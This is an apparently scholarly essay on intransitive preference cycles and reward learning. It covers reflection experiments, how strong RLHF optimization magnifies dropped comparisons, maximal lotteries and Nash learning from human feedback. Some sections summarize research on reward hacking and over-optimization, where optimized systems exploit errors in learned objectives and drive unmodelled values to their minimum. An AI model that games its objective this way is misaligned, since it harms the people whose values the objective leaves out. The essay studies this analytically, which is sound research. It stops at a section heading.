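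Defenders of idealization can hope that most reasonable procedures give the same result. Carlsmith says this is possible, and that even partial agreement would be useful. Hardly any of his possible reflective selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can safely conclude that doing so would be a mistake. In the running example, partial agreement rules out a world of misery, but the two women agree only that A+ is better than A. If a third person decided on reflection to rank worlds by average wellbeing, which puts A+ last, the three would not all agree on any pair.

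Relying on convergence also carries risks, as one reader of the essay pointed out. People with firm convictions who defer to a hypothetical self could lose something they think is worth fighting for, while people with no settled views would lose little. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves are better treated as advisers than as authorities. A person still has to choose which of them to listen to, and to that extent she creates her values instead of discovering them.

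### Whether reflection would reveal a mistake

Some philosophers would object that the matter is less open than this, because they think anyone who reflects properly will find an error in the cycle. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), John Broome holds that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than", as it is of "taller than". If so, someone who makes all three judgments contradicts herself, whatever her reasons for each. At least one of the judgments must then be false, but Broome needs a further theory to show which.

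His theory adds up how far each life is above or below a neutral level, at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. He thinks that the level is vague. In the running example its position matters a great deal. If v is the neutral level and each group has N people, the values are

A: N(100 − v)
A+: N(150 − 2v)
B: N(160 − 2v).

B is always better than A+, but A's place depends on v:

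| Neutral level | Ranking, best first | Judgments given up |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | B, A+, A | A over B |
| Between 50 and 60 | B, A, A+ | A over B, A+ over A |
| Above 60 | A, B, A+ | A+ over A |

Even people who agree with Broome about transitivity, and about adding up lives, could therefore drop different comparisons.

Michael Huemer (2008) takes a more definite position in *In Defence of Repugnance*, accepting the reasoning that leads from A to B and rejecting the intuition that A is better. He suspects that people have this intuition because they picture themselves living in each world and because they have a poor grasp of very large numbers. The first explanation fits the running example well, but the second fits it less well because B has only twice as many people as A.

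Huemer also defends transitivity by arguing that if every part of one combination is better than the matching part of another, and the parts don't affect each other's value, the first combination is better overall. Suppose three distant planets hold A+, B and A under one plan, and A, A+ and B under another. On the cyclic judgments, the first plan is better on every planet, so it should be better overall. But both plans contain the same three worlds in a different order, and it is hard to believe that rearranging them makes the universe better.

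Someone who accepts Temkin's Essentially Comparative View can reject the step from each planet to the whole, because the factors that matter when comparing the two plans as wholes need not be those that matter on each planet separately. Doing so means giving up a very natural way of building large judgments from small ones. Temkin's position also allows that people may still disagree after they have understood every argument. If he is right, a correct forecast of someone's reflection might be that she will keep all three judgments or remain torn about which to reject.

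### Experiments on revising inconsistent choices

Economists have tested a much simpler kind of reflection by showing people their own inconsistent choices. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) broke each conflict with expected utility theory into steps small enough to be self-evident, then let people reconsider. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) also asked people beforehand which rules they wanted to follow.

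Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates. In the first part, participants saw rules that used coloured circles to represent unknown lotteries, and decided whether to let each rule determine a choice for them. Under the transitivity rule, for example, anyone who had chosen black over grey and grey over white would get black rather than white. To check that people weren't just agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck included an opposite version of each rule. In the second part, participants chose between real lotteries. In the third, they saw every conflict between their choices and the rules they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Any decision could determine their pay.

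Across all six rules in the study, people who faced a conflict changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict in place in 37%. Transitivity was accepted by 83% of participants, compared with 11% for its opposite. Of those who accepted it, 43% violated it at least once. They changed their choices to fit the rule more often than average, in 66% of the 41 conflicts, and dropped it in only 5%.

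But most of these conflicts were unlike the cycles in the running example. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix shows that 32 of the 41 came from a list of choices between one lottery and various sums of money. A person might prefer $14.50 to the lottery but the lottery to $15. This is a cycle because $15 is better than $14.50, but nobody would consider giving up that judgment. Only nine of the conflicts were cycles among three lotteries. A second version of the experiment, in which people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of following a rule, added five more.

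| Type of conflict | Cases | Made consistent | Dropped the rule | Left as it was | Changed, still inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money list, main experiment | 32 | 22 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Three lotteries, main experiment | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Money list, $1 version | 35 | 27 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Three lotteries, $1 version | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

People removed the cycle in eight of the 14 cases with three lotteries, but 14 cases are too few to estimate how often people in general would do so. People may also have left conflicts in place without thinking them through. Nielsen and Rehbeck found signs that participants got tired of revising, especially in the $1 version, where they left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last.

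Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the main experiment, taking into account that each participant had made many choices. They compared how often people changed their choices to fit each rule with how often they changed them to fit its opposite. The difference was clear for only two of the six rules, one of which was transitivity. The other says that someone who picks a lottery from a set of three should also pick it when one of the others is removed. The researchers confirmed the result for the second rule with 451 new participants, but didn't retest transitivity because so few people accept its opposite that there would be little to compare it with.

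Another recent experiment points the other way. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, removed the opposite rules, which might have made the standard ones look better than they are. They let participants revise all their choices related to a rule together, whether or not there was a conflict. They also chose lotteries that give people a reason to violate the rules, namely to avoid regret. Here is a made-up example with three equally likely draws:

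| Ticket | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €10 | €20 | €30 |
| Y | €30 | €10 | €20 |
| Z | €20 | €30 | €10 |

The tickets offer the same prizes with the same chances. But someone who picks X over Y risks missing out on €20 in the first draw, while someone who picks Y over X risks missing out on only €10. If large regrets bother her disproportionately, she prefers Y to X, and for the same reason she prefers Z to Y and X to Z. As in Temkin's account, what counts against a ticket depends on which ticket it is compared with.

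Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the rule, and intentional if the person kept it and did not endorse the rule. About 70% of the violations that fit either description were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for three of the four rules they tested, including transitivity. The difference from the earlier results makes sense if people readily correct a slip on a list of sums of money but stand by a choice they have a reason for. Standing by such a choice is closer to the running example, though regret over a lottery ticket is still very different from a moral view about populations.

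None of these results shows that people agree on which choice to change. Nielsen and Rehbeck report how many people made their choices consistent, but not which choices they reversed, and they note that they didn't design the experiment for detailed comparisons of original and revised choices. Without such agreement, a group that needs a single objective can still have a preference cycle after each person's choices become consistent. Suppose everyone starts with the three judgments in the running example and, after reflection, reverses exactly one. If 40% reverse "A over B", 35% reverse "B over A+" and 25% reverse "A+ over A", each person now has a consistent ranking. But the original judgments still have majorities of 60%, 65% and 75%, so the group's cycle remains. It disappears only if more than half of the group reverse the same judgment.

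## What strong optimization does to dropped comparisons

A dropped comparison does no harm until a system acts on the scores. In the running example, Bradley–Terry training scores B only 0.068 above A, although 70% of people prefer A. A system whose choices depended only weakly on the scores would pick the two worlds about equally often, and the error would barely matter, but a system that always picked the higher-scoring world would pick B every time.

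### From scores to choices

A system's *policy* is the probability with which it picks each option. Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from some policy π₀, usually that of a pretrained language model, and looks for a new policy π that scores well without moving too far from the old one. It maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where r(y) is the score of option y. The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how far training has moved the policy. β is the optimization strength, and the larger it is, the less the penalty for moving counts.

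To find the best policy, suppose we raise π(y) slightly. The total changes at the rate

r(y) − (1/β)[log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1].

At the maximum this rate must be the same for every option, because otherwise shifting some probability from an option with a low rate to one with a high rate would increase the total. So log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals βr(y) plus a constant, which gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)).

Each option's starting probability therefore grows or shrinks exponentially with its score. With the fitted scores of the running example, and a start that picks each world a third of the time, the results are:

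| β | B | A | A+ | People who would prefer A to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the start) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 53% |
| 1 | 40% | 37% | 23% | 56% |
| 10 | 66% | 34% | 0.3% | 63% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 70% |

In the last column, an output of A counts as a tie, with half the people on each side. By β = 100, a score gap of 0.068 completely overrides a 70% judgment. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimization can magnify errors that looked minor when engineers fitted the scores.

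The size of the gap determines only how much optimization this takes. B becomes 99 times as likely as A once β reaches 4.6 divided by the gap, or about 68. Halving the gap would double the β required. In *best-of-N* selection, the size of the gap doesn't matter, because the system generates N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Starting from the same even split, it picks B in 98% of cases when N is 10, even if B leads by only a millionth of a point.

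Strong optimization also makes the result much more sensitive to how engineers collected the data. Comparing A with B somewhat more often than the other pairs is enough to give A the highest score. This hardly changes the system's behavior at β = 1, but at a high enough β the system switches from nearly always picking B to nearly always picking A.

Whichever single world the system chose, a majority would prefer another. But under the even split at the start, at most 55% of people prefer any given world to the output.

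Strong optimization also distorts consistent preferences. If A and B were the only options and the scores matched the 70% judgment exactly, the system would pick A 70% of the time at β = 1 and 98.6% of the time at β = 5. Halpern and colleagues call this *preference collapse*, because the system almost never picks the minority's favourite even though the scores are accurate. When the objective has dropped a comparison, the same process suppresses the option that the majority preferred in that comparison.

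### Searching for new options

So far the system could only choose among A, A+ and B. A more capable system may be able to bring about worlds that nobody has compared, and the scores then have to come from some general formula. Suppose a designer drops "A over B" and adopts total wellbeing, which fits the other two judgments. B has twice as many people as A, at 80% of the level. Nothing in the formula tells the system to stop there, so it can repeat the step:

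| Steps from A | People, compared with A | Wellbeing of each | Total, compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (world B) | 2 times | 80 | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 32 times | 33 | 10 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 11 | 110 times |
| 20 | 1 million times | 1.2 | 12,000 times |

Someone who could live with B instead of A may be appalled by the world after 20 steps. Her reason for preferring A to B, the quality of people's lives, gets stronger with every step, but the objective no longer includes her judgment that A is better. This loss has no obvious limit, whereas a system that concentrates on one member of a cycle at least ends up with an option people have seen.

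*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when an objective leaves out something people care about. In the model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each one. The attributes compete for resources, so beyond some point one can increase only if another decreases. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot changes the world to increase that objective until no further increase is possible.

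Their first result is that if the process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an unmentioned attribute were still above that value, the robot could raise its score by giving up a little of it and using the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute, so the process wouldn't have settled.

This outcome may or may not be bad overall. Their second result gives two conditions under which the loss can be as large as you like, whichever attributes the objective mentions and however the robot optimizes it. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, some unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns, where each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it takes, are typically enough to meet the first condition.

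They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but the last two are hard to measure, so they leave them out. Utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Here is one possible course of events, with invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute:

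| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community wellbeing | Robot's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot's score rises throughout, but true utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level, so a test stopped midway would have found nothing wrong.

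The model applies most directly when a concern appears only in the judgment that the designer dropped, so the finished objective gives it no weight. But an objective can drop a comparison and still count the concern behind it. Total wellbeing counts quality of life, for example, but it can increase however far quality falls if the number of people grows fast enough. The model also assumes that the person has a true utility function, which someone with cyclic judgments lacks, so it can't measure how much she loses. Even without that assumption, the model gives a reason to expect a system to sacrifice whatever its objective ignores.

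### Measurements of over-optimization

Researchers have measured how far a real reward model can guide a system before the results get worse. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced human judges with a fixed reward model and trained other reward models on its preferences. As they optimized harder against the trained models, the fixed model's score first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. In 2024 researchers reported a similar rise and fall with methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the pattern also appears when a system only selects among finished outputs.

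Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data to this picture. Their stand-in for human judges has 70 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its preferences have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained these on up to 300,000 comparisons, then used each to choose among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the achievable improvement by the judge's standard grows roughly as

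√min(log M, K).

Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Optimizing further than the data support risks making the results worse, so K should grow in step with log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log M by just 1.4, so more data help only slowly. The formula for M closely fitted the best results for every size of reward model, with or without random errors in the judge's answers, and for both best-of-N and the exponential rule derived above.

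These experiments show that optimization can exploit small errors in a learned objective, but those errors come from limited training data, not dropped comparisons. The judge gives every response a single score, so its true preferences contain no cycles. A reward model trained on more of the judge's answers gets closer to those scores and can safely guide stronger optimization. But more answers about A, A+ and B, in the same proportions, would still put B 0.068 above A.

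The rule about matching K to the data therefore offers no protection in the running example. Moving from an even split among three worlds to picking B every time takes a KL divergence of log 3, or about 1.1. The logarithm of 300,000 is 12.6, so a designer with that many comparisons could follow the rule and still pick B every time.

### Welfare lost because comparisons hide intensity

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much welfare people can lose when a system learns from comparisons alone. The paper assumes that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. It defines *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the trained system delivers. A distortion of 3 means that users could end up with a third of the best achievable average utility.

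Users in this model choose probabilistically, favouring responses they value more. The parameter η sets how sharply their choices respond to differences in utility (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to optimization strength). When η is 5, a user picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 about 99.3% of the time.

Suppose a fifth of users value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining four fifths value that response at 0 and the others at 0.1. When η is 5, every comparison looks like a tie. People choose between the first response and any other about equally often, because the fifth who feel strongly nearly always pick it and the rest, who hardly care, lean slightly toward the other. But the first response gives an average utility of 0.20 and the others only 0.08, so picking one of the others reduces average utility by a factor of about 2.5.

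Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this kind of loss if each user makes only one comparison. With many possible responses, the best guarantee any method can offer is a distortion of

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is 2.53 when η is 5. Maximal lotteries, which choose at random among options in a way that no other choice beats on average, achieve exactly this. Ordinary reward training, with no limit on how far the policy can move, picks the option with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is at most the square of the same expression, or 6.4 when η is 5, and for large η it can be about twice the best possible.

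These bounds measure welfare lost because comparisons don't show how strongly people feel. This loss is related to dropped comparisons but can occur without them. In the example with the four fifths, scoring every response equally would reproduce all the answers, so the objective drops no comparisons, but welfare still suffers. The bounds also assume that every user has consistent utilities, so they don't apply to one person who makes all three judgments about A, A+ and B, since her preferences give no utility to average.

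The two problems do appear together in another of their results. Suppose, again with η at 5, that 97% of users value response Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while the other 3% value only Y, at 1. X wins about 71% of comparisons with Y. Both nearly always lose to Z, but Y wins slightly more often (3.6% against 3.2%) because the 3% strongly prefer it. If nearly all the comparisons in the data involve Z, training ranks Y above X and drops the majority judgment that X is better.

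This does no harm as long as the system can produce Z. But if it almost never produces Z and starts out choosing X and Y equally often, optimization shifts it to Y. Average utility is then 0.03, whereas X would have given 0.19. Moving from an even split to always choosing Y takes a KL divergence of only 0.69, so a fairly strict limit on optimization would still allow it. Gölz and colleagues prove that such losses can grow exponentially with η.

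The example depends on people comparing one set of responses while the system chooses from another. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. If the compared responses come from the same distribution as the system's starting outputs, reward training that caps extreme scores comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. They describe the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and treat this as support for such training. The practical lesson for a designer worried about dropped comparisons is to ask people about the options the system will actually choose between.

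### The case that incoherence costs little

Strong optimization magnifies the gap between A and B, but it may also make a cycle irrelevant by moving the system away from both. Suppose we add a world C to the running example, with twice as many people as A, all at 100. C has the extra people, the equality and the high quality of life, so people who care about any of the three should like it. If 95% of people prefer C to each of the other worlds, Bradley–Terry training puts it about 2.8 points above A and B. The system then picks C 86% of the time at β = 1 and almost always at β = 10.

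Repair rules help here if they rank clearly better options above the cycle, as reversing the fewest judgments does. The cycle then matters only if none of those options is available. A designer can't count on one being available, though, since C needs more resources than A or B.

In *The low cost of human preference incoherence*, Armstrong argues more broadly for keeping people's quirks and even their biases in the objective. He fears losing a real preference more than including a mistaken one, and he thinks keeping the quirks does little harm. He compares a quirk to a one-off price control on bread. Loaves would shrink and bakers would sell more cake, which is somewhat wasteful, but people would adapt and lose little. The losses would be large only if the government kept adding rules to close each loophole.

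Armstrong says institutions already work around people's quirks in this way. Many people dislike weighing lives against one another, so health systems use bureaucratic procedures that spare individuals from doing so. An AI that gave weight to both survival and people's outsized fear of terrorism could stage impressive security measures to make people feel safe, while putting most of its effort into whatever saves the most lives. He expects more powerful AI systems to satisfy quirks more easily because they will have more strategies to choose from.

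Armstrong calls this reasoning by weak analogy and says it needs more investigation. One commenter worried that an AI could work around people's real preferences as easily as their biases. The reply was that the AI would still satisfy those preferences, but by a different route. That is reassuring if the objective accurately describes what people want, but an AI that satisfies a crude description of a preference may do little for the person who has it.

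Armstrong's argument has a more basic limit for dropped comparisons, because it shows that an AI can serve inconsistent preferences with little sacrifice only *if the objective includes them*. Once a designer has dropped "A over B", nothing in the objective directs the system to look for a route that respects it. The argument is therefore a good reason to keep the concern behind a dropped judgment in the objective, perhaps as a separate preference for quality of life, but not a reason to think that dropping the judgment is harmless. A system with that extra term would at least search for worlds like C.

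AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* offers another argument for the optimistic side. It says it is plausible that an agent that becomes more coherent will usually end up much as it was, only less conflicted. For example, if a creature doesn't care whether it trades ten or fifteen blue balls for a red one, settling on any number in that range would change its behaviour very little. This argument fits inconsistencies within a narrow range of similar options, but it is less convincing when a cycle connects options that are far apart.

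### Acceptable cycles and long chains

How much people stand to lose depends mostly on which options are in the cycle. Everyone in A, A+ and B has a life well worth living. If the system can only choose among these three, concentrating on B overrules most people but produces a world that few would call terrible. Thoma would likewise be content to rent any of her three apartments.

The chain of eleven pains is different because it runs from agony to mosquito bites. In the version where 62% of people prefer the bites to the agony, least squares reverses that judgment. Agony then has the highest score, but leads the next pain by only 0.027. If all eleven pains start out equally likely, the system picks agony 10% of the time at β = 1, 25% at β = 10 and 93% at β = 100. This overrules a smaller share of people than picking B over A does (62% against 70%), but the result is far worse for the person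 in agony.

Chains are most dangerous when nobody has compared their ends. Suppose people judge only neighbouring settings of the self-torturer's device, and 52.5% of them favour going up each time. Each setting then scores 0.1 above the one before, so setting 1000 scores 100 above setting 0. Even at β = 1, a system that starts by choosing evenly among all the settings ends up choosing from the top 50 settings 99% of the time. The objective accurately reproduces all of the nearly even judgments in the data, but it wrongly ranks setting 1000 above setting 0, a comparison nobody was asked to make.

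A designer can check for this before training by finding the highest-scoring option and asking people to compare it directly with a few ordinary ones. In the self-torturer's case, asking people to compare settings 0 and 1000 would expose the problem. Including that comparison in a least-squares fit would also correct the scores, provided that people preferred 0 to 1000 more strongly than they preferred each single step up and that the comparison had the same weight as each of the others. The check is harder when the system can invent options, because the highest-scoring one may not exist until the system invents it.

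### Limits on optimization

Another way to reduce the damage is to optimize less, but a weak optimizer also does less good. Suppose the choices include a world of misery that scores 3 points below A. At β = 1, the system picks misery almost 2% of the time. At β = 3, it picks misery only about once in 20,000 choices, and B leads A by just 50% to 41%. At β = 10, it almost never picks misery, but it picks B much more often than A. A moderate β works in this case because the gap between A and misery, which everyone agrees on, is more than 40 times as large as the contested gap between A and B. If the two gaps were similar in size, no value of β could remove the misery and still leave A and B roughly even.

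A limit on the KL divergence protects people more against a search for strange new options than against a system settling on one member of a familiar cycle. Always picking an option that started with probability p requires a divergence of log(1/p). That is 1.1 for B, which started at one in three, and 13.8 for an output that started at one in a million. A limit of 1.1 would therefore let the system always pick B but would hold the one-in-a-million output to about 10% of choices, which is still a lot if that output is catastrophic.

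Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two other safeguards. In the first, the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain in its score is a real gain, but this is hard to do when the set of attributes is large and unknown. In the second, the person watches what happens and keeps updating the objective to mention whatever she currently cares about most. If the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between updates, each stage is a real improvement. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state.

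That last result relies on her having a utility function, because repeated improvements add up to an overall improvement only if she has one. A person with the three judgments about A, A+ and B could approve every change the robot made and still end up where she began, like the stamp collector in the money pump.

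## Objectives that keep the cycle

Using a single score means deciding which comparison in a cycle to drop before the system makes any choice. Several proposals avoid this by giving up the single score. Some keep the strength of each pairwise judgment and choose at random among the options in a cycle. Others leave some options unranked, or let the choice depend on which other options are available.

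### Maximal lotteries

A *maximal lottery* is a random choice among options, with probabilities set so that no other choice, random or not, beats it on average in pairwise comparison. Germain Kreweras introduced it as a voting rule in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s. The probabilities depend on the margin in each comparison, which is the share of people who prefer the first option minus the share who prefer the second. In the running example, A+ beats A by 0.20, B beats A+ by 0.70 and A beats B by 0.40.

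Write a, p and b for the probabilities of A, A+ and B. If some world had a positive average margin against the lottery, always choosing that world would beat it. In a cycle of three, this rules out every lottery except the one where all three averages are zero:

A: 0.40b − 0.20p = 0
A+: 0.20a − 0.70b = 0
B: 0.70p − 0.40a = 0.

So p is 2b and a is 3.5b, which gives probabilities of 54% for A, 31% for A+ and 15% for B. Bradley–Terry training ranks B first because of its large win over A+, but in the lottery the same win keeps B's probability low. The lottery has to include B, since A+ would beat any mixture of only A and A+, but B beats A+ so heavily that a small chance is enough.

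If only two of the worlds are available, the lottery always picks the one that the majority prefers, so it respects all three judgments between pairs. If one option beats every other, the lottery always picks it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) argues that AI training should aim for this result. In the paper's example, two people out of five rank red first, green second and blue third, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. A majority prefers blue to each of the other colours, so the lottery picks blue. But red has the higher Borda score, because it wins seven of its ten comparisons and blue wins only six.

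They tested this on copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with 2,048 artificial comparisons per dataset. Ordinary reward training produced a model that nearly always answered red. When they left green out, it nearly always answered blue, although preferences between red and blue hadn't changed. A method that approximates maximal lotteries led to blue both times. In a third test, the rankings of three equal groups formed a majority cycle. The lottery method gave each colour about a third of the time, while ordinary training settled on green, although the rankings gave no reason to favour it.

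Duplicates also do less damage. Adding B′, which people judge just like B, moved A to the top of the reward-trained ranking, but in the lottery A and A+ keep their probabilities and the two versions of B split B's original 15%. Halpern and colleagues warn that this protection covers exact copies but not near-copies. For example, if everyone slightly prefers one version of A to another, the preferred version takes A's whole share.

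The strongest theoretical support for maximal lotteries comes from Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no ordinary voting rule meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Brandl and Brandt showed that maximal lotteries are the only random rule that meets a version of those conditions. This is a good argument when a cycle comes from pooling people's judgments, since it concerns how to treat different voters. It is less clear why one person who stands by all three judgments in a cycle should want to choose among the options by chance.

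Before the draw, no more than half of people prefer any particular world to the lottery, if a tie counts as half. Afterwards, 60% would rather have A+ if the draw picks A, 85% would rather have B if it picks A+, and 70% would rather have A if it picks B. The average, weighted by the lottery's probabilities, is 69%, compared with 60% if A is always chosen. For a single irreversible choice, then, the lottery leaves more people on average wanting a different world than dropping the preference for A+ over A and choosing A. Randomizing is easier to defend when the choice recurs, as when a language model answers the same question for thousands of users.

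Choosing at random is also a poor way to settle a cycle that includes a terrible option. In the version of the chain of eleven pains where 88% of people judge the mosquito bites better than the agony, the maximal lottery picks the agony about 6% of the time if every pair that nobody compared counts as a tie. Least squares does better here because it ranks the mosquito bites first.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues can reply that reward training also makes arbitrary choices, as it did with green. Halpern and colleagues add that the spread of a lottery's probabilities shows disagreement among people that can't be seen from a single winner. A designer could calculate the probabilities just to show people this disagreement before an irreversible decision, without making the draw.

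### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model has too many possible responses to list them all and solve the equations, so *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies the same idea to whole policies. Engineers first train a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. The model does not have to give either response a score. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that if engineers force the model's log-odds to be the difference of two scores, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

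They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither side can improve on alone. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that it is a maximal lottery, provided people who are indifferent choose at random. When no response has a majority against all the others, the solution has to mix several of them, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

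A common way to find the equilibrium is self-play, in which the system competes against its own responses. At each step, a response becomes more likely if it has a high average win rate against the current policy. This average is a Borda score whose comparison group changes as the system learns. When the policy starts evenly split among the three worlds, B has the highest average, so the first step favours B. As B becomes more common, A does better because it beats B, and then A+ does better because it beats A. The policy can keep circling, so guarantees often cover only the average of the policies from every step. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that a modified update brings the latest policy itself to the equilibrium. Their proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response some probability, as the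 one in the running example does.

Engineers usually also penalize both policies for moving away from the starting policy π₀. If τ is the strength of the penalty, the equilibrium satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

This is the exponential rule for reward training, with 1/τ as the optimization strength and the response's average win rate in place of its score. For the running example, with an even start, it gives:

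| Penalty τ | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 31% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 22% | 28% |
| 0.01 | 55% | 29% | 16% |
| 0 (the maximal lottery) | 54% | 31% | 15% |

With a moderate penalty, B is still more likely than A+, and B comes last only when the penalty is weak. Chen and colleagues call this kind of shift an unavoidable bias of methods that use a penalty. A designer who chooses Nash learning to respect a cycle therefore also has to check how far training has moved the system from its starting point.

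In the original experiments on summarizing text, the best policies were trained against a blend of the current policy and the starting one. According to the survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), one of them won 59.8% of comparisons with a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, as judged by another language model, PaLM 2. The original paper, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, cautions that one method learned from a preference model and the other from a reward model, so the quality of those models may explain part of the gap. The experiment also didn't test whether preferences among the summaries formed cycles.

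### A score plus a cyclic component

Preference models can represent cycles in different ways. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proposes the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which predicts the log-odds that people prefer y to y′ as

r(y) − r(y′) + c(y, y′).

The first part is a difference of scores. The second changes sign when the two responses swap places, and it can represent a cycle. Its simplest form places each response on a circle, where a response beats any other that is less than half a turn ahead of it. If A, B and A+ are a third of a turn apart, A beats B, B beats A+ and A+ beats A. With the least-squares scores and a cyclic component of 1.00 for each comparison, the model reproduces all three log-odds in the running example.

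An earlier design, the General Preference Model, uses only the cyclic component. With a single circle, it cannot represent both the cycle and world C, which people prefer to all three worlds in the cycle. For C to beat A, A+ and B, all three would have to lie within the half-turn ahead of it, but three options in a cycle never fit into half a circle. Adding more circles helps, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that for any fixed number of circles, the model cannot represent some cycles together with an option that beats every option in them. The hybrid can represent both the cycle and C by giving C a high score.

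The researchers tested this with artificial preferences among four responses, where three formed a cycle and the fourth was better than all three. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned the three comparisons with the best response, and then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid finished the first stage sooner and ended up more accurate than the General Preference Model. The single-circle version of that model never learned the cycle.

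They then trained all three kinds of model on a public preference dataset, starting once from Gemma 2B and once from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. RewardBench 2 measures how often a model picks the right response out of four. For the other two tests, they used each preference model to train a language model through three rounds of self-play, and AI judges compared the language model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model.

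| Test (preference model's starting point) | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 accuracy (Gemma) | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2 accuracy (Llama) | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (Gemma) | 40.1% | 40.3% | 43.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (Llama) | 40.6% | 41.1% | 40.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate (Gemma) | 40.9% | 42.1% | 43.6% |
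| Arena-Hard win rate (Llama) | 43.7% | 41.2% | 44.6% |

Before this training, the language model won 33.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and 29.9% on Arena-Hard, so self-play with any of the three models produced most of the improvement. A human annotator agreed with the AI judge on 88% of a sample of 500 AlpacaEval comparisons.

The hybrid's advantage is small, and it may not come from representing cycles. RewardBench 2 tests whether a model identifies the right answer, not whether it predicts loops in people's preferences. The two components are also not fully separate. The theory requires the responses' positions in the cyclic component to average to zero, but in one trained model they didn't, and the paper acknowledges that this component may contain some of the ranking.

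The best results came from changing the weights of the two components during training, with most of the weight on the scores. On Arena-Hard, this raised the win rate with the Gemma preference model from 43.6% to 46.8%. By the paper's formula, the cyclic component has no weight in the first round, 29% of its normal weight in the second and 42% in the third, while the scores get extra weight throughout. The opposite schedule, which emphasizes the cyclic component early, did worse on AlpacaEval than constant weights.

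The hybrid model can store all three judgments about A, A+ and B, but it doesn't determine what a system should do with them. In these experiments, self-play favoured responses with high average win rates against five samples from the current policy, so a short run could still favour B even though the preference model predicts that 70% of people prefer A.

### Uncertain and partly ordered objectives

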